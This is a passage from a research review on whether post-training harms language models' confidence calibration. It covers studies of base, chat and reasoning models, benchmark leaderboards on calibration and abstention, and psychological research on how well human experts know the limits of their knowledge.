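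The linear map is the best evidence in these studies that the information is still inside the tuned model. Once fitted, the map used only the tuned model's activations, and it scored 0.150 on the same MMLU answers, almost as well as the base model. It also worked after every stage of Olmo 2's post-training. The tuned model's own ECE on TriviaQA rose from 0.16 after SFT to 0.20 after DPO and 0.21 after RLVR, while the map's fell from 0.06 after SFT to 0.03 after both later stages. If those stages had destroyed the information that the map relies on, its ECE should have risen.

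Tan and colleagues conclude that calibration information is "not entirely lost during post-training". That is a fair summary, but the map has millions of parameters, all fitted to imitate the base model. The result shows that someone with access to the activations can recover a good confidence estimate. It leaves open whether the tuned model itself uses that information, for example when a user asks how sure it is.

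Confidence borrowed from the base model also becomes less useful as the tuned model improves. On questions that only the tuned model can answer, the base model's low confidence reflects its own inability to answer, so disagreement-aware alignment discards many of them. The problem should be worst for reasoning models. Tan and colleagues had not tested complex reasoning, but *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) tested five Qwen3 models on mathematics, science and trivia questions. For every model and dataset, confidence from the base model did poorly compared with agreement among the reasoning model's own samples.

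### Whether right and wrong answers still look different

*Probabilities of Chat LLMs Are Miscalibrated but Still Predict Correctness* (2024) is the largest study of discrimination in tuned models. Plaut, Nguyen and Trinh gave 14 chat models about 21,000 multiple-choice questions from five datasets, each in two phrasings, and recorded the probability of the chosen letter. Most models were clearly overconfident, and more accurate models were not reliably better calibrated. The correlation between accuracy and ECE was −0.21, which could easily be chance.

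Discrimination varied widely. Average AUROC was 0.86 for GPT-4 Turbo, 0.82 for Llama 3 70B and 0.76 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, but only 0.52 for Falcon 7B, whose answers were barely more accurate than guessing. AUROC tended to rise with accuracy across models, with a correlation of 0.83, but there were exceptions. For example, SOLAR 10.7B got 67% of answers right but had an AUROC of 0.60, while Llama 3 8B got 59% right and had an AUROC of 0.71.

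The surviving information was useful in practice. Plaut and colleagues used 20 labelled questions to choose a confidence threshold below which a model would decline to answer. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two, and declining scored zero. The threshold raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score from 1.7 to 27.0 per hundred questions, and GPT-4 Turbo's from 60.0 to 65.2.

They conclude that fine-tuning distorts the uncertainty information without erasing it. Their results rule out complete erasure in the better models. But they tested no base models, so an AUROC of 0.76 might be the same as the base model's, or it might be what remained after a large drop.

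The studies in which discrimination collapsed mostly used other readouts. Huang and colleagues measured sample agreement in their trivia experiments, and Leng and colleagues measured stated confidence in a Llama 3 model they had trained with a reward model that favoured high confidence. In the trivia experiments, classifiers trained on activations could still separate many right answers from wrong ones, so the information had survived where an ordinary user couldn't see it.

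The effect on calibration also depends on the training method. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports that on Qwen3-4B, SFT raised average AUROC from 0.81 to 0.88 and cut calibration error from 0.16 to 0.03, while DPO and GRPO made confidence less reliable. The paper proposes another round of SFT after reinforcement learning to restore reliability.

In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) directly compared a base model with its chat version. They asked both 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 models 1,000 questions from each of two datasets, sampled 12 answers to each question, and measured uncertainty by how much the answers differed in meaning. They then repeated this with the 12 samples spread over six paraphrases of each question.

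| AUROC | Base, one wording | Chat, one wording | Base, six wordings | Chat, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| Natural Questions | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.78 | 0.73 |

With a single wording, the chat model discriminated much worse than its base model. Paraphrasing hardly changed the base model's results but recovered about half of what the chat model had lost. The chat model tended to repeat its answer when the wording stayed the same and change it when the wording changed. Some of its uncertainty had therefore moved from variation among samples to variation among wordings, which ordinary resampling doesn't measure.

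The other half of the gap remained even with six wordings. Cox and colleagues interpret the chat model's sensitivity to wording as a sign that post-training overfitted it to particular phrasings. That would mean post-training damaged the model and did not just change how it expresses its estimate. Their evidence comes from one pair of small models from 2023, and the two models may have got different questions wrong, which also affects AUROC. Still, this kind of comparison matters most for the hidden-uncertainty view, and the Llama 2 results support that view only in part.

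## The case that more capable models know their limits better

There is reason to expect greater competence to improve calibration, since judging an answer takes much of the same knowledge as finding it. A model can't notice that two answers fit a question if it has come across only one of them. If so, an overconfident tuned model may just not be capable enough yet.

People who argue for this view often fail to separate the different sources of competence. One is scale, meaning more parameters, data and computing power in pre-training. Another is training a model to reason at length before it answers, either by RLVR or by SFT on the reasoning of a model trained with RLVR. A third is letting a model think for longer, which leaves its weights unchanged. Only training to reason is a form of post-training, so an improvement in calibration from scale or thinking time could hide a loss from post-training,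 but it wouldn't show that no loss occurred.

### Larger models

In an early comparison of larger and smaller tuned models, Wei, Nguyen and colleagues at OpenAI (2024) tested four models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions (*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*). They asked each model to state its confidence as a percentage. They also asked every question 100 times and counted how often the most common answer came up. By both measures, GPT-4o was better calibrated than GPT-4o mini, and o1-preview was better calibrated than o1-mini. All four overstated their confidence when asked for a number, but o1-preview's answer frequencies roughly matched its accuracy. *Chinese SimpleQA* (2024) reports that the larger models' stated confidence was also better calibrated among four Qwen2.5 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters.

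Much of this could arise simply because an overconfident model's calibration error falls as its accuracy rises. GPT-4o got 38% of the questions right and GPT-4o mini 9%. If both had claimed 90% confidence on every question, their calibration errors would have been 0.52 and 0.81, with no difference in self-knowledge.

Larger models' calibration advantage is also less reliable on longer answers. *LitCab* (2023) found that larger Llama models were better calibrated on answers of a few words but not necessarily on longer ones. It also found that GPT-2 XL, a small, older model, had lower calibration error than much larger models. *Calibrating Long-form Generations from Large Language Models* (2024) likewise found that more powerful models were not always better calibrated. They tended to do better when they could choose which questions to answer, but the paper attributes this partly to the fact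 that they produce more good answers to choose from.

Kadavath and colleagues saw calibration improve with size in base models, while Nakkiran and colleagues found no link between accuracy and calibration error. Measures that adjust for accuracy should give better evidence on this question than expected calibration error (ECE). Liu and colleagues' survey of metacognition also finds a consistent association between model size and these adjusted measures, but the data come from models with fewer than 9 billion parameters or from commercial models of undisclosed size.

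SimpleQA also shows why "knowing its limits" needs a precise definition. Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest model in its family, declined 75% of the questions, got 5% right and got 20% wrong. Claude 3 Opus, the largest, declined 40%, got 24% right and got 37% wrong. Opus was right more often when it answered, but it also gave almost twice as many wrong answers. If a wrong answer loses as many points as a right one gains, the two models score about the same, and if wrong answers lose more than that, Haiku scores higher.

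### Models trained to reason

The best evidence that more capable models know their limits better comes from models trained to reason. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models of about 32 billion parameters with ordinary chat models from the same families. Each model answered 1,000 questions from each of six datasets and rated its confidence on a ten-level scale from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". In 33 of the 36 comparisons, the reasoning model did better on every calibration measure, including discrimination.

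| Chat model → reasoning model | Questions | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 → R1-Distill | TriviaQA | 72% → 73% | 0.13 → 0.04 | 0.77 → 0.78 |
| | NonambigQA | 52% → 49% | 0.30 → 0.20 | 0.72 → 0.75 |
| GLM-4 → GLM-Z1 | TriviaQA | 81% → 82% | 0.08 → 0.03 | 0.68 → 0.78 |
| | NonambigQA | 64% → 57% | 0.25 → 0.21 | 0.64 → 0.72 |
| EXAONE 3.5 → EXAONE Deep | TriviaQA | 72% → 69% | 0.13 → 0.10 | 0.75 → 0.76 |
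| | NonambigQA | 51% → 45% | 0.30 → 0.29 | 0.72 → 0.74 |

*NonambigQA is a set of search queries with a single clear answer.*

Higher accuracy can't explain these gains, because accuracy barely rose on TriviaQA and fell on NonambigQA. The reasoning models improved mostly by expressing less confidence. Average confidence on NonambigQA fell from 81% for Qwen2.5 to 69% for R1-Distill, assuming both models were overconfident at every confidence level. Discrimination, or how well confidence separates correct answers from incorrect ones, improved less, except in the GLM pair. On the non-mathematical part of SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, the Brier score improved from 0.42 for Qwen2.5 to 0.31 for R1-Distill, but the AUROC rose only from 0.52 to 0.54, still close to chance.

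Qwen3 should be the cleanest test, because the same weights can answer with or without thinking first. But its published thinking-mode results match those of QwQ, a different model, to three decimal places on every dataset. One set is presumably a copying error. With the duplicate set excluded, the reasoning models are still better calibrated in 27 of 30 comparisons.

It is less clear that reinforcement learning improves calibration. R1-Distill learned to reason by SFT on traces from DeepSeek-R1. Another model in the study, OR1-Preview, is R1-Distill with added reinforcement learning, and the two were almost equally well calibrated. With the added training, ECE rose from 0.04 to 0.05 on TriviaQA and from 0.20 to 0.22 on NonambigQA, while AUROC rose by about 0.01 on both.

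The chat models in these comparisons had also been post-trained. The study therefore shows that one kind of post-trained model expresses its confidence better than another, but it doesn't show whether either is as well calibrated as its base model.

### The same two models with the opposite result

Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, argue that training to reason often worsens calibration. Their evidence includes one of the same model pairs, Qwen2.5 32B and its R1-Distill version. They counted the factual questions each model left unanswered, then compared accuracy and the calibration of stated confidence on questions that every model in the comparison had attempted.

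| Model | Not attempted | Accuracy, shared questions | ECE, shared questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, chat | 1,136 | 12.5% | 0.60 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, R1-Distill (SFT) | 102 | 10.5% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, reinforcement learning | 103 | 10.0% | 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, chat | 2,492 | 17.4% | 0.59 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, R1-Distill (SFT) | 76 | 17.5% | 0.64 |
| Qwen2.5 32B, reinforcement learning | 63 | 17.1% | 0.60 |
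| DeepSeek-V3, chat | 480 | 27.5% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-R1, reinforcement learning | 81 | 34.6% | 0.32 |

Yoon and colleagues found that R1-Distill 32B had a much lower expected calibration error (ECE) than Qwen2.5, but here its ECE was higher. One likely reason is that the questions here were harder. The models got 17% right, compared with about half on NonambigQA and more than 70% on TriviaQA. Yoon and colleagues note that R1-Distill rarely stated a confidence below 55%. A model that never went below 55% could be well calibrated on TriviaQA, but at 17% accuracy its ECE would be at least 0.38.

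Difficulty alone doesn't explain why R1-Distill was more overconfident. The prompts differed between the studies, and the shared questions are a selected group because they exclude the 2,492 that the chat model declined. R1-Distill answered nearly all of those, with accuracy that Tu and colleagues describe as modest. Losing those abstentions may matter more to a user than the change in ECE.

DeepSeek-R1, by contrast, became better calibrated, and higher accuracy doesn't fully explain the improvement. If both DeepSeek models were overconfident at every confidence level, average confidence fell from about 77% to 66% while accuracy rose by 7 points. Tu and colleagues attribute the improvement largely to R1 attempting more questions, but that can't affect results on the questions both models answered.

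Training a model to reason doesn't always reduce abstention. On SimpleQA, Wei and colleagues found that GPT-4o mini declined to answer 1% of the questions, while o1-mini declined 29%. The two were about equally accurate, so o1-mini answered fewer questions incorrectly, 63% compared with 91%. Since reasoning models have moved in both directions, willingness to abstain seems to depend on how a developer trains the model.

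### Thinking for longer

Yoon and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning itself improves calibration. They cut off each model's reasoning at 10% intervals, from 0% to 100% of its length, and asked for an answer and a confidence level at each point. On the trivia questions, accuracy stayed fairly stable, while the reasoning models' calibration and discrimination mostly improved steadily as the reasoning went on. The chat models showed no consistent improvement, and on NonambigQA their Brier scores were best before they had done any reasoning.

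The researchers then edited R1-Distill's reasoning and asked it for a confidence again:

| Reasoning shown to R1-Distill (TriviaQA) | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 0.04 | 0.78 |
| Without the final assessment of confidence | 0.06 | 0.76 |
| Without phrases such as "maybe" and "I think" | 0.11 | 0.84 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.16 | 0.73 |
| None | 0.15 | 0.69 |

Considering alternatives mattered most, and explicitly reasoning about confidence mattered little. Without the alternatives, the edited text contains only support for the final answer, so it is not surprising that a model reading it becomes more confident. The result suggests the model bases its stated confidence largely on the text it has just written. Removing the hedging phrases made the model more overconfident but slightly improved discrimination, so the hedges had lowered its confidence without helping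 to identify the wrong answers.

Ordinary chat models also improved when the prompt included three examples of R1-Distill's reasoning. For GLM-4 on TriviaQA, ECE fell from 0.15 to 0.03 and AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.80, while accuracy went from 78% to 80%. No weights changed, so at least some of the benefit comes from how a model thinks when it answers and doesn't require training it to reason. But calibration did not reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues made reasoning models think longer by adding the word "Wait" when the models were about to stop.

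*Reasoning about Uncertainty* reports less favourable results. Mei and colleagues tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort. On average, more effort raised accuracy and lowered ECE, but the effect depended on the questions. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, accuracy rose by 10.8 points and ECE fell by 5.5. If the models were overconfident throughout, their average confidence must have risen by about 5 points, about half as much as accuracy. On SimpleQA, where reasoning can't supply a missing fact, accuracy rose slightly and ECE rose more.

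More reasoning effort harmed calibration most clearly on questions that a model got wrong at every effort level. ECE on these questions equals the model's average confidence, because its accuracy is zero. Going from low to high effort raised ECE by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. Extra reasoning can help a model find a better answer, but it can also raise the model's confidence in a wrong answer by producing more arguments for it.

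These results are more compatible than the papers' titles suggest. Thinking helps when it turns up real alternatives or exposes a mistake. The errors that remain still look convincing to the model after it has checked them, and these are the hardest to flag. Mei and colleagues also gave a fresh copy of each model the earlier reasoning and asked it to look for flaws. This improved the calibration of o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, especially on SimpleQA, but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident.

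Liu and colleagues collect other findings that count against a general benefit. Sha and colleagues found that long reasoning raised accuracy but made models worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and that in some model families the smallest reasoning model was best at this. Their tasks all involved manipulating digits, so the results may not apply to other subjects. Barkan and colleagues asked models to predict whether they would succeed at a task. Leading models did better than chance, but reasoning models did no better than the others.

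### Released models on Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 expert-level questions, has the longest public record of calibration for commercial models. Each model answers and states its confidence, and the leaderboard reports a root-mean-square calibration error,

$$\sqrt{\sum_{m} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\big(\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\big)^2}\,,$$

as a percentage. This is like ECE but gives large gaps more weight. Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* leaderboard shows errors falling from 80 or more for most early models to between 20 and 51 for the most accurate ones by late 2026.

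Rising accuracy forces some of that fall. A model that is overconfident at every level has an ECE equal to its average confidence minus its accuracy $a$. Confidence can't exceed 100%, so

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \bar{c} - a \le 1 - a.$$

At 5% accuracy, the largest possible ECE for such a model is 0.95, and at 80% it is 0.20. The root-mean-square error can go somewhat above this limit when accuracy varies between bins, but a model that always claims 100% scores exactly 100 minus its accuracy on either measure. That makes a useful point of comparison:

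| Developer | Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Error if it always claimed 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 97 |
| | GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 75 |
| | GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 68 |
| | GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 56 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 78 |
| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.4% | 51 | 54 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 96 |
| | Claude Opus 4.6 | 34.4% | 46 | 66 |
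| | Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 64 |

The calibration errors come from Scale. Wikipedia's article *Humanity's Last Exam* also lists Scale's results for GPT-5.4 Pro, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Opus 4.7 in its May 2026 version, and for GPT-5 Pro and Opus 4.6 in its February version. The accuracies of the four older models match those in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an online summary of the benchmark.

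The raw calibration error can be misleading, as Google's models show. It fell by 21 points between Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but accuracy rose by 25 points, so Gemini 3.1 Pro's error is even closer to what it would be if the model claimed certainty every time. OpenAI's models did improve between GPT-4o and GPT-5. GPT-5's average confidence was at most about 75%, compared with at least 82% for GPT-4o, even though GPT-5 got nine times as many questions right. In OpenAI's models after GPT-5, the error fell by less than accuracy rose. Between Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, the error rose by a point and accuracy rose slightly.

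Accuracy doesn't determine calibration on *Humanity's Last Exam*. Another model on Scale AI's leaderboard has 46.5% accuracy, almost the same as Gemini 3.1 Pro's, but its calibration error is 20, compared with 51 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Less accurate models showed a similar spread a year earlier. In the leaderboard's August 2025 results, one model had 20.3% accuracy and an error of 34, while Gemini 2.5 Pro had 21.6% accuracy and an error of 72.

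The way the organisers chose the questions also makes the early errors look worse. They accepted a question for review only if several leading models had answered it wrongly or, for multiple-choice questions, had done no better than chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence and gets 100 wrong. If a test-maker keeps only those 100, the model's accuracy on the test is zero and its calibration error is 90 percentage points. Later models were not used to select the questions, so some of the improvement since 2025 may come from a weaker selection bias. Wrong answer keys have the opposite effect, raising the measured error more as models become more accurate, because confident, correct answers are marked wrong. Wikipedia's article cites an investigation by FutureHouse, which suggested that around 30% of the answers to text-only chemistry and biology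 questions could be incorrect.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

A model can also show it knows its limits by declining to answer. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026) tests this with factual questions from law, health, software engineering and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, with no penalty for abstaining. A separate hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers as a share of the questions the model did not get right.

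When Artificial Analysis launched the first version in November 2025, even the best models scored only slightly above zero. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that Claude 4.1 Opus led because it gave few wrong answers, while the leading OpenAI and xAI models owed their places mainly to accuracy. The published accuracy and net scores show how later models changed:

| Model (first version of the test) | Right | Net score | Wrong | Hallucination rate |
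|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 16 | 40% | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 33 | 22% | 49% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 20 | 37% | 86% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 61% | 37 | 24% | 62% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 65% | 43 | 22% | 63% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 43 | 24% | 73% |

*The last two columns follow from rounded figures and may be off by a few points.*

Artificial Analysis recorded almost no change in accuracy between the two Gemini models, but wrong answers fell by nearly half. Google had made the model abstain much more often without measurably increasing its knowledge. Yet on Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Pro still reported near-certainty in almost all its answers. Declining a question and stating confidence in an answer are separate behaviours, and a developer can improve one while the other stays poor.

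OpenAI's improvement also came mostly from fewer wrong answers. GPT-6 Astra scored 44, up from 20 for GPT-5.5. Claude models had the three highest accuracies in the same Artificial Analysis results, at 67%, 66% and 65%, so Astra answered at most 65% of the questions correctly and at most about 21% wrongly. Higher accuracy therefore accounts for at most 8 of the 24 points it gained.

Anthropic's models look different. Net score rose with accuracy in the results for Opus 5 and Fable 5, and from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, accuracy rose 2 points while wrong answers also rose about 2 points. These models learned more facts but did not get better at declining to answer when they didn't know.

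Artificial Analysis removed the easiest questions in October 2026, so scores on the current version are not comparable with earlier ones. Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current version with 79% accuracy and a net score of 67, which means that about 12% of its answers were wrong. When it answers, it is right about 87% of the time. But its hallucination rate, the share of questions it doesn't get right that it answers wrongly instead of declining, is more than half. Two versions of Gemini 4 have a rate of only 4%, but their net scores are no higher than 64, so they answer at most about two thirds of the questions correctly.

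Neither the hallucination rate nor the net score is enough on its own. A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, and LFM3-1.7B, with just 1.7 billion parameters, has the third-lowest rate, at 8%. Under the net score, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, so a well-calibrated model that maximized its score would still give many wrong answers.

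Developers publish their own hallucination rates, but these are hard to interpret as evidence of calibration. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave its hallucination rate as 4.2% and that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, as 12.2%. According to Fortune's *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics amid rare delay* (2026), the company changed these within hours to 2% and 9.4%, saying it had made fixes to allow users to make meaningful comparisons. Sol's rate went from about three times Astra's to almost five times, with no change to either model. A falling rate may mean that a model knows more, abstains more or recognises its mistakes better. Only a measure of confidence can distinguish these explanations, and the model reports that Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense checked don't include one.

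### Why successive releases can't isolate post-training

Successive models in these series differ in much more than their post-training, so comparing them can't show whether post-training has stopped harming calibration. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement credits the model to work "across pre-training, reinforcement learning, and alignment". Tests of the released model measure only the combined effect of these changes. A better base model might supply better uncertainty estimates, reinforcement learning might then distort them, and separate training in abstention might hide the damage.

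Leading developers rarely release their base models, so outsiders usually cannot measure how well calibrated a model was before post-training. A commercial model could be better calibrated than its predecessor and still much worse calibrated than its own base model. Test conditions also vary between releases. For example, Artificial Analysis ran Claude Fable 5 with Opus 4.8 as a fallback, so some of the answers may have come from Opus 4.8.

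Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro come closest to a controlled comparison, because accuracy stayed the same between them while the abstention rate changed. A developer can therefore change how often a model abstains without changing its accuracy. But the two models may have had different weights before post-training, so we can't tell which stage of training changed the abstention rate.

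## The case from human experts: knowing more without knowing one's limits better

Psychologists have been testing since at least the 1970s whether human experts are better than novices at saying where their knowledge ends, and the experts have often done no better. They should do better if judging an answer takes much of the same knowledge as finding it. One interpretation is that knowing a subject and knowing the limits of that knowledge are separate abilities, so a person can master a subject and still have little idea which answers to doubt.

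The claim that competence and calibration are separate is weaker than the claim that competence erodes calibration. The first implies that learning more leaves a person about as overconfident as before, and the second implies that it makes them more overconfident. To tell which is true, a study has to compare experts and novices fairly, which is difficult.

### Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments

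In 1977 Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff published an article on whether people who know more are also better at judging how much they know. *Calibration of Probabilities* (Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips, 1976) describes the experiments behind it. Most used questions with two possible answers, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone. People chose an answer and then gave the probability that it was right, from 50% to 100%.

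People's confidence showed no sign of calibration on two tasks they knew almost nothing about. They judged whether European or Asian children had drawn a set of sketches, and got 53% right. They also judged whether stocks would rise or fall over three weeks, and got 47% right.

A little knowledge improved both accuracy and calibration. Two other groups studied ten examples of handwriting, then judged whether a European or an American had written each sample. The group whose examples were correctly labeled got 71% right and was much better calibrated than the group without labels, which got 51% right.

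The researchers also gave general knowledge questions to 50 psychology graduate students and sorted the results by how much each student knew and how hard each question was. The most knowledgeable students were underconfident on the easiest questions, while the least knowledgeable were overconfident on the hardest. Calibration was good between these extremes. The most knowledgeable students got 69% of the hard questions right with an average confidence of 71%, and the least knowledgeable got 85% of the easy ones right with an average confidence of 82%.

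These results show that calibration changes with knowledge, but not that knowledgeable people have more insight into their limits. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff thought experts might have such insight, because experts have considered their whole subject and could recognise where their knowledge stops. To test this, they gave psychology graduate students 50 questions on psychology and 50 on general knowledge. The students got 76% right and were equally well calibrated on both sets. Their expertise in psychology gave them no extra insight when the questions were equally hard for them.

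The test is limited because it compared one group of students with themselves, and because graduate students are not senior experts. But a similar comparison between groups had much the same result. The researchers took 73 questions answered by graduate students and matched them with 73 that undergraduates had found equally hard. The graduate students were slightly better calibrated when they gave probabilities of 50% or 100%, but this difference was small compared with the effect of difficulty.

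### The hard-easy effect

People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. It arises because people adjust their confidence to the difficulty of a test, but not enough. Across 16 of Lichtenstein and Fischhoff's experiments, accuracy ranged from 43% to 92%, while average confidence ranged only from 65% to 86%. The correlation between the two was 0.91.

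If the lowest confidence went with the lowest accuracy and the highest with the highest, a straight line between them gives a rough rule for the average confidence $\bar c$ at accuracy $a$:

$$\bar c \approx 0.65 + 0.43\,(a - 0.43).$$

| Accuracy | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 68% | 18 points |
| 65% | 74% | 9 points |
| 80% | 81% | 1 point |
| 90% | 85% | −5 points |

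Suppose a novice and an expert set their confidence by the same rule, and neither has any special insight into their own accuracy. If the novice gets 65% of a set of questions right and the expert gets 80% right, the expert will be far less overconfident. If the expert then answers harder questions and also scores 65%, the difference disappears. So an expert who outscores novices on the same test will tend to look better calibrated simply because the test is easier for her.

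The effect is not just a product of sorting the answers afterwards. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff gave 48 new people a test of only hard questions and 45 others a test of only easy ones. Each group's calibration curve looked almost the same as the curve for questions of the same difficulty in a mixed test.

Some hard questions are also misleading. Lichtenstein and colleagues give the example of asking whether potatoes are native to Ireland or Bolivia. On a test with many such questions, even people who are well calibrated in daily life will look overconfident. In *Why Do Fools Think They Are Wise?* (Patton and Dunning, 2026), the psychologist David Dunning reports that people are about 80% sure they know in which season the Earth is closest to the sun, but only 15% correctly choose winter.

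Koriat (2018) examines the view that the poor calibration in several studies comes entirely from unrepresentative questions. Koriat also argues that representative questions create their own problem, because they may explain why researchers conclude that people can generally tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Confidence is a good guide on ordinary questions, where the answer that feels right usually is right, but on misleading questions the answer that feels right is wrong. The choice of questions can therefore affect measured discrimination as well as calibration.

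### Bridge players and other professionals

Some experts do know their limits better than amateurs. In bridge, a pair of players bids for a contract to win a certain number of tricks. In 1987 Gideon Keren asked expert and amateur players how likely a contract was to succeed. The experts' probabilities closely matched how often contracts succeeded, while the amateurs were overconfident. Weather forecasters are also well calibrated. Like expert bridge players, they judge the same kind of event repeatedly and soon learn the outcome.

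Results from other professions are less encouraging. Many of these studies ask for a range instead of a probability. A person gives a low and a high value for an unknown quantity, such as next year's sales, and says she is 90% confident that the truth lies between them. *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008) reviews earlier work and reports that such ranges usually contain the truth only 30% to 60% of the time.

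In a 1992 study by Russo and Schoemaker, professionals in advertising, petroleum and money management gave ranges with 90% or 95% confidence, but the ranges usually contained the truth only 40% to 60% of the time. That study had no novices for comparison. In 2003, Önkal and colleagues asked both experts and well-informed novices to forecast exchange rates. The experts' best guesses were more accurate, but their 90% ranges contained the true rate no more often than the novices' did.

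Two further studies in the review had contrasting results. In 1991 Yates and colleagues found that graduate finance students were more overconfident about changes in stock prices than undergraduates, which would count as erosion of calibration if the graduates were more expert. But the two groups made very similar predictions, so they may have differed little in relevant knowledge. In 1982 Tomassini and colleagues asked professional auditors for ranges that should contain the true value 98% of the time, and the ranges did so 93% of the time. But the researchers had given the auditors detailed training in probability and let them revise their answers, so expertise may not explain the result.

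### Closer estimates and narrower ranges

McKenzie and colleagues designed their study to separate expertise from other differences between people. They recruited 92 students at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD) and 43 information technology (IT) professionals. Everyone gave 90% ranges for 40 quantities, 20 about the university and 20 about the IT industry, so each group was expert on half of the questions.

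This design matters because the groups differed in age, education and sex, and one set of questions might have been harder than the other. If professionals are more cautious than students, for example, they will give wider ranges in both subjects. If expertise has an effect, each group should instead do better than the other in its own subject.

Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of UCSD students in graduate programs. The rest asked for quantities, such as the number of undergraduates. The instructions told people to expect about four misses in 40.

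| Questions | Ranges containing the truth, experts | Ranges containing the truth, novices | Experts' estimates | Experts' ranges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | closer to the truth | narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | closer to the truth | no narrower |

*McKenzie and colleagues took the middle of each range as the person's estimate.*

On the percentage questions, experts and novices were about equally overconfident, and the small difference between them could be due to chance. The experts knew more, since the midpoints of their ranges were closer to the true values. If their ranges had been as wide as the novices', more of those ranges would have contained the true value. But the experts also gave narrower ranges, which cancelled almost all of that gain.

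A simple model shows why this can happen. Suppose a person's errors follow a normal distribution centred on the truth with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each range extends a distance $w$ either side of the estimate. The share of ranges that contain the truth is

$$2\,\Phi(w/\sigma) - 1,$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Only the ratio of $w$ to $\sigma$ matters, so an expert who halves both her errors and her ranges is exactly as overconfident as before. To contain the truth 90% of the time, $w$ has to be about 1.64 times $\sigma$. The rates of 44% and 41% correspond to ratios of 0.58 and 0.54, so both groups' ranges were only about a third as wide as they needed to be.

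The experts narrowed their ranges roughly in line with their smaller errors, which suggests that they knew approximately how much better their estimates were than the novices'. But like the novices, they underestimated how wrong any of their estimates could be. Narrower ranges are also more useful. McKenzie and colleagues give the example of a house that sells for $500,000. A range of $480,000 to $520,000 helps a buyer much more than one of $200,000 to $800,000, although both contain the price.

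On the quantity questions, by contrast, experts did better, by 43% to 36%, a difference too large to dismiss as chance. Most of it came from the IT industry questions, where the students made larger errors than the professionals but gave narrower ranges. McKenzie and colleagues treat this result as an exception because they suspect the numbers were too large for the students to handle. The true values averaged more than 27 billion for the IT questions and about 12,000 for the university ones. They may be right, but they did not test this explanation, and experts were somewhat less overconfident on half of the study's questions.

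People expect experts to do much better than this. In a second experiment, 136 other students looked over the percentage questions and predicted the results. They expected 75% of the experts' ranges to contain the truth, but only 44% did. For novices they expected 48%, close to the actual 41%. They correctly predicted that experts would give closer estimates and narrower ranges, but wrongly assumed that the closer estimates would more than make up for the narrower ranges.

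The study measured people's knowledge of a subject rather than their practice at making judgements about it. A student knows the university well but rarely has to estimate what share of its students come from San Diego, whereas Keren's bridge players judged contracts every time they played. The two findings are compatible if calibration depends more on practice at a particular judgement than on general knowledge of the subject.

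### Confidence in wrong answers

Overall overconfidence doesn't show whether experts can tell which of their answers are wrong. In *Metaknowledge of Experts Versus Nonexperts*, Han and Dunning (2024) studied this in climate science, psychological statistics and investment. People answered questions in their field and gave their confidence in each answer. One question asked whether a *p*-value of 0.03 means that the null hypothesis has a 3% chance of being true, which is a common misunderstanding.

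The experts were less overconfident than the non-experts overall and more confident in their right answers. But they were at least as confident as the non-experts in their wrong answers. Han and Dunning found that both groups had similarly low resolution, the part of the Brier score that measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. They conclude that expertise makes people more certain of what they know but "conceals awareness of what one does not know."

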